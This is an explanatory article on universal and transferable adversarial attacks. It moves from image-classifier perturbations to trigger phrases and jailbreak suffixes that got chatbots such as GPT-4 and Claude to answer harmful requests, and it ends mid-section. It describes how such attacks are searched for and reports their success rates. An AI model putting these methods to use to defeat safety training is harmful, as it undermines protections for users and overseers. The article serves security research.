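# Universal and transferable adversarial attacks as evidence about shared exploits across minds

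## What universal and transferable attacks are, and what they might show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a system give a wrong or unwanted response. The textbook case is a photograph with a faint layer of noise added. The photograph looks the same to a person, but an image classifier (a program that assigns labels to pictures) confidently mislabels it. Most such attacks work on one picture and one program, but some work much more broadly. A universal attack is a single fixed alteration that works on most inputs to a given system. A transferable attack works on a system other than the one it was designed for.

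Researchers documented both universality and transferability in image classifiers and later in language models, the programs behind chatbots. The findings are interesting beyond computer security because two networks that different teams trained separately have no obvious reason to fail on the same input. When they do, they may share a weakness, which raises the question of whether it extends to all networks, to people, or perhaps to any mind that is good enough at the task.

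### Trained networks, weights and seeds

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, and numbers called weights that set how strongly one unit affects another. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input, and computes an answer from the list.

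Developers make a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, with much less data, so that the model answers questions helpfully and declines some requests. An attack on a chatbot's refusals bypasses behaviour added in post-training, although it may work because of something the model learned in pretraining.

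A number called the training seed fixes the random choices made in pretraining and post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used models whose pretraining seed set the starting weights and the order of the data, and whose post-training seed set only the order of the training examples. Two pretraining runs that differ only in their seed can reach nearly the same overall accuracy and still disagree on individual inputs. "Separately trained" can therefore describe a rival company's model with its own design and corpus, or a model made from the same recipe with a different seed. Transfer is much more surprising in the first case.

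### How an attack works, and what a fair test needs

Adversarial examples are older than the current wave of neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, list early cases from 1988 and from work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make them, and it borrows the machinery of training. Training calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the network's error. An attacker who has the weights can run the same calculation on the input instead, hold the weights still, and change each pixel in whichever direction makes the error grow. The simplest version takes a single step. In the notation that Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, use for it, the alteration is

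$$\rho = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla J(\theta, I, \ell)\big)$$

where $I$ is the clean image, $\ell$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the error. The symbol $\nabla J$ stands for the list of slopes, one per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative.

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A budget of 4/255 lets each pixel value move by at most 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which is hard to see. A budget can also limit how many pixels change. Akhtar and Mian describe an attack that could alter only one pixel, by any amount, yet fooled three networks on about 71% of the test images. Text has no equally natural scale, since changing one word can change the meaning of a whole passage, and attackers on language models often add whatever they like as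 long as the original request stays intact. A success rate therefore means little without its budget, and rates for images are hard to compare with rates for text.

An early explanation for why a change as small as 4/255 can have an effect was that networks behave almost linearly. As a toy model, suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and every weight has size $w$. An attacker who moves each value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon n w$, because the small effects add up. With random noise of the same size, some changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel and the typical shift is only $\epsilon \sqrt{n}\, w$. The adversarial change is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective in this toy model, which is about 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values.

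Because of that gap, a fair test includes random disturbance of the same size. If random noise fools a classifier as often as the attack does, the classifier is fragile in general and the attack has not found a particular flaw. The equivalent for a language model would be a random string as long as the attacker's. A test also needs the success rate with no attack, since some models comply with the request alone. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) left out of their transfer charts every request that a model already answered with nothing added.

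An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose, such as "toaster". Targeted attacks that transfer are better evidence of a shared weakness. A disturbance might cause errors in two classifiers for unrelated reasons, and an untargeted test would count both errors as successes. But two classifiers with 1,000 labels each are unlikely to both choose "toaster" by accident.

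### Universality and transfer are separate properties

Akhtar and Mian warn readers not to confuse universality, which concerns how many images a perturbation works on, with transferability, which concerns how many models it works on. Either can occur without the other. A perturbation computed for a single image may fool a dozen classifiers on that image but have no effect on any other, while another perturbation may work on nearly every image but only against one classifier.

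Usage of these terms varies. Ball and colleagues call it "intra-model transfer" when an attack optimised for one request also works on other requests to the same model, and "inter-model transfer" when it works on another model. Most of the field would count intra-model transfer as universality.

Researchers usually report transfer as a grid of attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the attack has its intended effect. The attacker builds the attack on one model, the source model, and then tries it on a different one, the target model. In the invented figures below, each of the first three rows stands for one fixed alteration, which a tester applies to the same thousand images on every model.

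| Attack built on | Success on model A | Success on model B | Success on model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 45% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 95% | 12% |
| Model C | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| None (random noise of equal size) | 5% | 40% | 8% |

The diagonal (90, 95, 85) gives each attack's success on its own source model. These figures measure universality, because each attack applies the same alteration to a thousand images. The other cells in the first three rows measure transfer. The attack from model B is the most universal of the three but hardly transfers.

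The bottom row shows how often noise alone succeeds, which is the baseline for judging transfer. The attack from A succeeds on B 45% of the time, but noise succeeds on B 40% of the time, so this is weak evidence of transfer. The attack from B succeeds on A only 20% of the time, but that is better evidence that A and B have something in common, because noise succeeds on A just 5% of the time. Transfer in the grid is also lopsided, since C's attack works well on A but A's attack does almost nothing to C. Real models can show the same pattern. Ball and colleagues found that attack strings from a Llama model transferred better to a less strictly trained Qwen model than Qwen's did to Llama. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that traces transfer mainly to the target's own vulnerability and the source model's complexity, neither of which is a flaw that the two models share.

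The set-up around a model can greatly affect how well attacks seem to transfer. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle payments, ran every attack on all 14 models and counted a success when the agent made a payment it had no permission to make. At Levels 2 to 4, 83 of 2,809 attacks defeated at least one model, and none defeated more than five. At Level 5, where the agent's prompt told it to comply, 13 of 853 multi-message attacks defeated 13 models each. The testers attributed the Level 5 result to that instruction, but a reader who didn't know about it could mistake the result for very strong transfer.

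Every such count also depends on which attacks are treated as the same. A tester may copy an input exactly or reuse its trick in fresh wording. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, built most of their attacks by rewriting public ideas. They expected word-for-word copies to do worse, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. Two models might thus be open to the same trick even if no single text defeats both, so the failure of an exact input to transfer is weaker evidence against a common weakness than it first appears.

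### Two meanings of "universal jailbreak"

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its restrictions are meant to prevent. People use "universal jailbreak" in two senses, one referring to universality and the other to transfer.

A universal attack usually means one attack that works on many requests to one system. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines it as a vulnerability that consistently gets past Claude's safety measures across many topics. In an earlier contest, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, participants received ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the one guarded model to answer all ten in detail. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) uses the term the same way and treats transfer to other models separately.

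Other writers use "universal" for one attack that works on many systems. The abstract of *Dark LLMs* (2025), for example, reports a universal jailbreak that compromised multiple leading models and got them to answer almost any question, so the claim covers both many models and many questions.

The FAR.AI test shows that an attack can be universal on one model but not on another. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal on a model if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous subject area. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts put together. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert attacks and 63 of the random ones were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 231 and 18. No attack from either set was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues add that this does not prove those two models secure, since the attacks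 were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the model's replies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. "Universal" here means that for each system, some jailbreak works across many harmful requests, not that one jailbreak works on every system. The finding would be true even if each model had a weakness unique to it, so it doesn't by itself show that models share weaknesses.

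### From transfer to minds in general: five claims

Someone who wants to reason from these attacks to a conclusion about minds has to establish five things.

1. An attack built on one system succeeds on another.
2. It succeeds there because both systems have the same flaw.
3. They have the same flaw because they learned from the same data, or for the same task.
4. People have the flaw too.
5. Minds that reflect at length would still have it.

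Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. If we accept that the attacks transfer, and give each of the remaining four claims a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is about 24%. If an earlier claim were false, the final claim could still be true, because reflective minds might share weaknesses for reasons unrelated to image classifiers or chatbots. But the attacks on networks would then be no reason to believe it.

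As the invented grid showed, an attack can transfer without a common flaw if the target is weak against nearly everything. A shared exploit is an input that defeats several minds because they have the same weakness, not through coincidence or general disruption. To find evidence of one, researchers can compare the attack with random disturbance, check whether the targets make the same specific mistake, or examine whether the attack changes the networks' internal representations in corresponding ways.

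If several networks share a flaw, it could come from a common design, training method or ancestor, as when two companies adapt the same base model. Language models also read much of the same internet, but shared data doesn't seem to be enough to explain shared flaws. When Chang and colleagues gave models the same data and safety training and changed only the pretraining run, the models broke on noticeably different jailbreaks. A flaw that comes from a particular corpus should also be absent from a mind that learned from something else. Only a flaw that comes from the task itself, such as recognising objects or following an argument, would give much reason to expect the same flaw in minds of a very different kind.

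The argument is harder to extend to people, because the classic adversarial image fools the network but not the human viewer. One explanation for such images, mentioned by Vassilev and colleagues, is that networks rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that help prediction on ordinary data but that a tiny change can reverse, and they do not match what people perceive. If that is right, this reliance could give networks a shared flaw that people don't have. Showing that people share it would take experiments on people, and these would also need random disturbance as a comparison, since anyone will misread a picture that is distorted enough.

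A further step is to reflective reasoners, minds that can examine their own reactions and arguments, take time, and revise their conclusions. Someone who misjudges a picture after a fraction of a second may judge it correctly after a minute, and someone who falls for a sales trick may see through it the next morning, so a lapse under time pressure is poor evidence about considered judgement. More thought doesn't always help, though, because a mind that can follow long arguments can also follow a bad one further. Only evidence from minds that had time to think, and used it, could settle whether shared exploits also work on reflective reasoners.

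## Universal perturbations that fool many image classifiers

Image classifiers gave researchers their first clear evidence of transfer. According to Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, two groups published attacks in 2013, Battista Biggio's earlier in the year and Christian Szegedy's near its end. Szegedy's paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported that they transfer.

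The flaw can carry over to a network trained on entirely different pictures, though much more weakly than to one trained on the same pictures, so it is not just an accident of one training run. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* using MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training pictures into two halves, trained a network on one half, and altered new pictures just enough to fool that network every time. They then showed the altered pictures to two other networks. A network trained on the same half, but with a different number of units, made errors on 26.2% of them. A network with the same shape as the original, but trained on the other half, made errors on 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 2% to 3%. When the researchers enlarged the alterations by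 more than half, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused errors on less than 3%.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, scattered as densely among ordinary images as rational numbers are among the reals. That would make transfer hard to explain, because two networks have no obvious reason to share the same pockets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the vulnerable regions are broad. Almost any large enough change to an image in roughly the right direction will cause an error, and the directions that work are similar across networks that have learned the same task.

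Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether different classifiers make the same mistake. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then showed them to a simple linear classifier. When both got a digit wrong, the two classifiers gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. With nine wrong digits to choose from, chance would give about 11%, although the true baseline is higher because some digits are easily confused. Agreement was lower, at 54.3%, for a network of a very different type, which responds only to inputs close to stored examples. The researchers acknowledged that their linear account did not explain all of the transfer.

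### A linear example

A toy case shows how two classifiers can share a weakness even if they differ a lot. Suppose classifiers A and B each take 1,000 input values, multiply each value by its own weight, and add up the results. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Every weight is +1 or −1, and A and B have the same weight at 600 of the 1,000 positions.

An attacker who knows only A lowers each input value by 0.01 where A's weight is +1 and raises it by 0.01 where A's weight is −1. Each of the 1,000 changes lowers A's score by 0.01, so the score falls by 10. In B, 600 changes lower the score and 400 raise it, so the score falls by 200 × 0.01 = 2. Random changes of the same size typically move either score by about 0.3.

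In general, if the classifiers agree on a fraction $p$ of their $n$ weights and the attacker changes each value by $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{shift in B} = \epsilon n (2p-1),$$

while A's score shifts by the full $\epsilon n$ and noise shifts either score by about $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, as in the earlier toy model.

Two unrelated classifiers would agree on about half the positions by chance, and the attack on A would do no more to B than noise. But larger inputs need less agreement for an attack to transfer. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, agreement on 51% of the weights would make the transferred attack almost eight times as strong as noise. Transfer between large networks is therefore weaker evidence of deep similarity than it seems, since a slight tendency to learn the same weights could be enough to cause it.

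The example also shows why one perturbation can work on many images. The shift in score depends on the weights and the alteration but not on the image, so a fixed pattern lowers A's score by 10 on every input. The label changes if the shift pushes the score past zero. If a picture scores 1 on both classifiers, the pattern fools both, but if it scores 5 on both, the pattern fools only A. How well an attack transfers therefore depends on how confident the target model is, not only on how similar it is to the source.

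When a classifier has only two labels, cat and dog, a pattern that lowers every image's cat score can cause cats to be labelled as dogs, but it also makes dogs less likely to be mislabelled. The pattern can therefore fool the classifier on only one of the two labels. This limit hardly matters with 1,000 labels, because a pattern that pushes every image towards one label can fool the classifier on nearly every image.

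### One pattern for thousands of photographs

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that such patterns exist for the large networks that then led the field. They looked for one alteration $v$ that stays within a size limit $\xi$ and changes the label of most images:

$$\|v\| \le \xi, \qquad P\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $k(x)$ is the label the network gives to image $x$, and $\delta$ is the largest share of images on which the attack may fail.

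Their method starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current pattern already changes a photograph's label, the method moves on to the next one. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that changes the label, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result if needed to stay within the size limit. After several passes, the pattern changes the label of most photographs in the set.

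For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made a pattern from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 10 of 255 steps. When tested on 50,000 new photographs, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on the networks they were built for. A pattern made from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per label, still fooled the network GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones. Most of the changed images received one of a few dominant labels, as the toy example would suggest.

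They next tested each pattern on five other networks trained on the same photographs. In the table, each row is a pattern and each column is a network they tested it on.

| Pattern built on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
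| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% |

The pattern from VGG-19 fooled every other network more than 53% of the time, and the one from VGG-16 did so at least 55.8% of the time. The average over all 30 transfers is about 52%. Transfer was strongest between networks with nearly the same design, at 72% to 74% between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between the older, shallower VGG-F and CaffeNet. The least successful transfer, from GoogLeNet to VGG-16, still changed 39% of labels.

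These numbers are impressive, but any change of label counts as a success, and the table doesn't include random noise for comparison. All six networks also learned from the same photographs, so the table can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the task.

The weakness was also hard to remove. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on photographs carrying universal patterns, but a new pattern built against the retrained network still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. One network also has many such patterns. They built five for GoogLeNet by going through the photographs in different orders, and the five overlapped little. That fits the toy example less well, since a linear classifier with two labels has a single most damaging pattern.

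### Non-robust features

Linearity explains how small changes can add up, but not why separately trained networks would learn similar weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the similarity comes from the data. Photographs contain many faint but predictive non-robust features, and networks learn them because training rewards anything that improves accuracy.

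They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

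A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but a small change to the image can make it misleading. Having a tail is probably a robust feature of dogs, because no invisible change can remove a tail. A slight regularity in texture, spread over thousands of pixels, could predict "dog" just as well, but an attacker could reverse it without anyone noticing.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For each photograph, they chose a wrong label, altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and then labelled it that way in the new set. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

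The new network classified 63.3% of normal photographs correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with ten labels. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%. The new network had apparently learned what cats look like from the faint "cat" patterns in pictures of other things. If the alterations were meaningless glitches of the original network, it should have learned nothing useful.

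However, because each wrong label was random, the attack might have added a little ordinary, visible evidence for the new label to the picture, and the new network could have learned from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy the new network reached on a different image collection. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version that rules out this explanation by giving every class one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs became "cat", for example. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to call dogs cats and do worse than chance on normal photographs. Theirs got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10.

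Transfer follows from this account. If the faint patterns are in the data, networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same ones, and an alteration that reverses them will fool all of these networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the original attacks transferred best to the designs that learned most from these pictures.

### Flaws that belong to one network

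Some adversarial examples rarely transfer between networks. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to build examples that exploit only one network's peculiarities. He trained a network on CIFAR-10, along with ten more from different random starting weights. He then searched for alterations that made the first network give a chosen wrong label while the other ten still gave the correct one. These alterations produced the chosen label 98.6% of the time on the first network, but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained network that was not used in the search. Alterations from a standard attack worked 99.6% of the time on the first network and 52.1% on the new one.

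Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each picture the label of the next class in a fixed order. A network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of normal pictures correctly, well above chance. A network trained on the non-transferring examples classified 2.5% correctly, because it had learned to match what the pictures visibly showed with the next class's label.

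This showed that private flaws exist and are easy to find if one looks for them. Nakkiran concluded that whether adversarial examples are bugs or features depends on how the attacker finds them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the bugs would not get rid of adversarial examples, since some come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples no longer transferred between models and were no longer useful as training data, as their theory would predict.

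The two sides of the dispute ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Avoiding whatever fooled ten networks was enough to stop an attack from transferring to an unseen eleventh, so the eleventh must have largely shared the weaknesses those ten had in common. This shared set was large enough that a standard attack, which made no attempt to transfer, exploited it about half the time. However, all of these networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights.

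### Do universal patterns work the same way?

The relabelling experiments used a separate alteration for each picture. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that universal patterns, even though they have to work on every picture, rely less on features that networks share than single-picture alterations do.

They built patterns that push any image towards a chosen label and repeated the relabelling experiment with ten broad classes of ImageNet photographs. A network trained on individually altered pictures classified 74.5% of normal photographs correctly. One trained on pictures with universal patterns got 23.2%, slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell as each pattern had to work on more pictures, from 34.3% for 16 pictures to 19.1% for 256. Universal patterns also transferred less well than individual alterations,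 both to a second network of the same design and to a VGG-16 network.

Yet the universal patterns made more sense to people. When Park and colleagues magnified a pattern for "bird", it contained bird-like shapes, and these had the most effect on the network. The pattern also worked after they shifted it sideways, whereas alterations made for individual images did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. One reading is that a universal pattern acts more like a faint extra object on top of a photograph than like a reversal of the photograph's subtle clues. Networks could be vulnerable to the same faint object because they have all learned what birds look like and give too much weight to weak traces of them. That would still be a shared weakness, but a more ordinary one than sensitivity to patterns that no person can perceive.

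Other universal patterns do not depend on clues to any particular label. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) computed such patterns without any photographs. They adjusted random noise until the layers of a network responded to it as strongly as possible on average, so that the response would drown out any image the noise was added to. With the same limit of 10 steps per pixel, these patterns changed between 43.6% and 81.6% of labels on the networks they were computed for. On other networks they changed 41.3% on average, not very far below the average for the patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built from 10,000 photographs.

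Mopuri and Garg also tested patterns built using ImageNet networks on networks of the same or nearly the same design that had learned to recognise 205 kinds of places instead of objects. For VGG-16, the success rate changed by 4 percentage points, compared with 19 for a pattern built from photographs. For GoogLeNet, the changes were 6 and 24 points.

The training data may still matter, because the attacked network learned its internal filters from data even if the attacker used none. But the result suggests that some of the sharing comes from filters that networks of this kind develop when trained on almost any set of photographs. This case also looks the most like general disruption, since the attack is designed to overload the network and any change of label counts as success.

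### Other accounts of what networks share

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) argued that many non-robust features are small pieces of things that people see, such as a cat's whiskers. The researchers trained networks on relabelled pictures, so that only non-robust features could help, and then tested them on pictures reconstructed to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance, which is about 11% with nine labels. They scored 24% to 31%, and 22% to 25% even when the relabelling made visible features misleading. So at least some non-robust features are related to features that people recognise, which makes it a little less far-fetched that people might share part of the weakness.

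Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. For example, suppose a network stores three features in two numbers, as three arrows 120 degrees apart. Pushing the internal state one unit along the first arrow also lowers the readings for the other two features by 0.5 each. In a large network, an attacker could nudge hundreds of irrelevant features very slightly so that the side effects add up on the one that matters.

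On this account, an attack would transfer between two networks only if they arranged their features similarly. Networks would share flaws if the data determines which features can safely overlap, but each would have its own flaws, like those Nakkiran found, if the random starting weights determine the arrangement. Interference is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. The alterations that Ilyas and colleagues made taught a new network to recognise normal photographs, which they should not have done if they merely exploited overlaps inside one network.

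### Stricter tests and defended systems

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that common tests exaggerate how much ordinary classifiers share weaknesses, but that defences against attack make weaknesses more alike.

They argue that common tests can mistake general damage to the picture for a shared weakness, because attackers often get a budget of 16/255 and succeed if the target gives any wrong label. They therefore either reduced the budget to 4/255 or kept it at 16/255 and required a chosen wrong label. They also used only pictures that every system classified correctly before the attack, built each attack on a single source model, and gave the attacker no access to the target. The results below are for the strongest of the seven attacks they tried, which was built on the network ResNet-50.

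| Test | Success on ResNet-50 itself | Average success on three other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 99.8% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 96.4% | 14.3% |
| Chosen label, 16/255 | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Chosen label, 4/255 | 95.0% | 0.3% |

The attack still worked on its own network in every test, but its transfer to other networks collapsed. The 2016 table of universal patterns is open to the same criticism because it used a budget of 10/255 and counted any change of label as a success.

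But the lower figures may understate what the networks share. In the linear example, the attack on A moves B's score only a fifth as far as A's, because the classifiers agree on only 60% of weights. Doing the same damage to B takes five times the budget, so a test with a small budget would mostly miss their common weakness. The size of the change also can't fully explain the 71.9%, because a simpler attack with the same 16/255 budget fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time. The 11.7% for chosen labels is well above the roughly 0.1% that chance would produce.

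Wang and colleagues also tested purifiers, defences that clean an image before a classifier sees it. Some blur or compress the image. Others use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add noise and then reconstruct a clean picture. They built an attack through one diffusion purifier and tried it on eight others at 4/255. It succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, ranging from 58.0% to 96.2%. An ordinary attack that ignored the purifiers fooled most of the diffusion-based systems only about 5% or 6% of the time.

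The 80.4% average includes a classifier with no purifier, but leaving it out only lowers the figure to 79.5%. A bigger problem is that every system in this test used the same ResNet-50 classifier and differed only in its cleaning step, so the attacker had the weights of the network it needed to fool. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier is not enough for attacks to transfer, since attacks built through a simple blur succeeded on some diffusion purifiers less than 10% of the time. That shows that the purifiers matter. The 80.4% is good evidence that the cleaning steps have similar gaps, but because the classifier never changed, it is no evidence about whether separately trained classifiers share a flaw.

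Adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from adversarial examples as well as normal pictures, are the better test of their claim. Wang and colleagues compared four of these with different designs. For each picture, they mapped which pixel values would raise a network's error if increased, which would lower it, and which would make little difference. The maps of ordinary networks were scattered and had almost nothing in common, while those of adversarially trained networks concentrated on the object in the picture and resembled one another. A plausible reason is that adversarial training removes the many faint clues on which networks can differ, so they all rely on the same visible object.

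Sharing an architecture did not have the same effect. Attacks transferred poorly in both directions between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, with success rates of at most 6.4% at a perturbation size of 4/255.

Attacks rarely transferred between adversarially trained classifiers, however. A simple attack at 4/255 succeeded on another such classifier 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% when the same attack went from the ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues point out that adversarially trained classifiers are hard to fool even directly, so they divide the transfer rate by the direct rate. Direct attacks succeeded 14% to 42% of the time, and transferred attacks succeeded about a tenth to a third as often. By this measure, the weaknesses that remain after adversarial training are more alike, but there are far fewer of them,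 and most are still not shared.

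## Trigger phrases and jailbreak suffixes that work on several language models

The closest text equivalent of the faint patterns that fool image classifiers is a short string that steers a model's answer regardless of the rest of the input, although a reader can see the added words. Researchers traced the success of some early strings to quirks in the training data. Later strings got commercial chatbots to answer requests they normally refuse, and the source of that weakness is harder to identify.

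### Trigger phrases and the data behind them

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes an automated search for short phrases that push a language model towards a chosen answer on almost any input. One model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Adding three words cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search excluded obvious words of praise or blame.

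A single word was enough in another task, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues chose words using two models and kept a third for testing. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding one of the five best words cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to below 1% on average. Accuracy fell slightly less for the two models used to choose the words.

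The three models failed together because they had learned the same shortcut from the same collection of sentence pairs, and someone who learned English elsewhere would have no reason to share it. In that collection, some words appear far more often in contradictory sentences than in others, and the most effective trigger word ranked first on that measure. Wallace and colleagues then took highly ranked words straight from the data, without searching against any model, and each word cut one model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to between 1.5% and 3.8%.

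Triggers for reading comprehension transferred less evenly. In this task a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and the trigger contained a false answer. Triggers built on one source model made it give exactly that answer 32% to 48% of the time, depending on the type of question. On three models with other designs, the rate ranged from 4% to 50%. Word associations explained only part of the triggers' success. The models also seemed to choose whatever looked like the right type of answer, such as a name for a "who" question. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the source model gave the false answer at least 96% of the time.

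The last target was GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. A nonsensical trigger built using its smallest version produced explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, and 58% of the time on a version three times the size. One word from the trigger, the name of an ethnic group, produced such statements only 2% of the time by itself.

### Suffixes against commercial chatbots

Companies later trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find suffixes, strings that make a model more likely to comply when added to the end of a request. They developed the suffixes on two small families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests.

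| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The attack became famous for the results in the bottom row, but that row counts a request as answered if any of four strings worked. For PaLM-2, a Google model, the researchers also drew eight replies and counted a success if any of them complied. The third row is better evidence of universality because it tests a single string. That string worked about 30% of the time on average across the five models, far more often than the request alone. Neither of the researchers' baselines was random text of the same length, so the table can't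 show how often an arbitrary string would have worked.

Claude 2 mostly resisted. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some requests before the model saw them. They also had an explanation for why GPT-3.5 did so badly. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a copy of its victim, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a network and its copies. The transfer to Claude and Google's models led them to suggest that some sharing may be normal among language models with similar training sources. (Later researchers compared 20 models to test whether similarity predicts shared jailbreaks.)

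### The dispute over universality

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) rebuilt suffixes by the same method and tested them on 13 open models. To isolate the suffix's effect on each model, they subtracted the success rate of the same requests without a suffix. Some suffixes transferred to MPT and Guanaco, but the average gain was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling.

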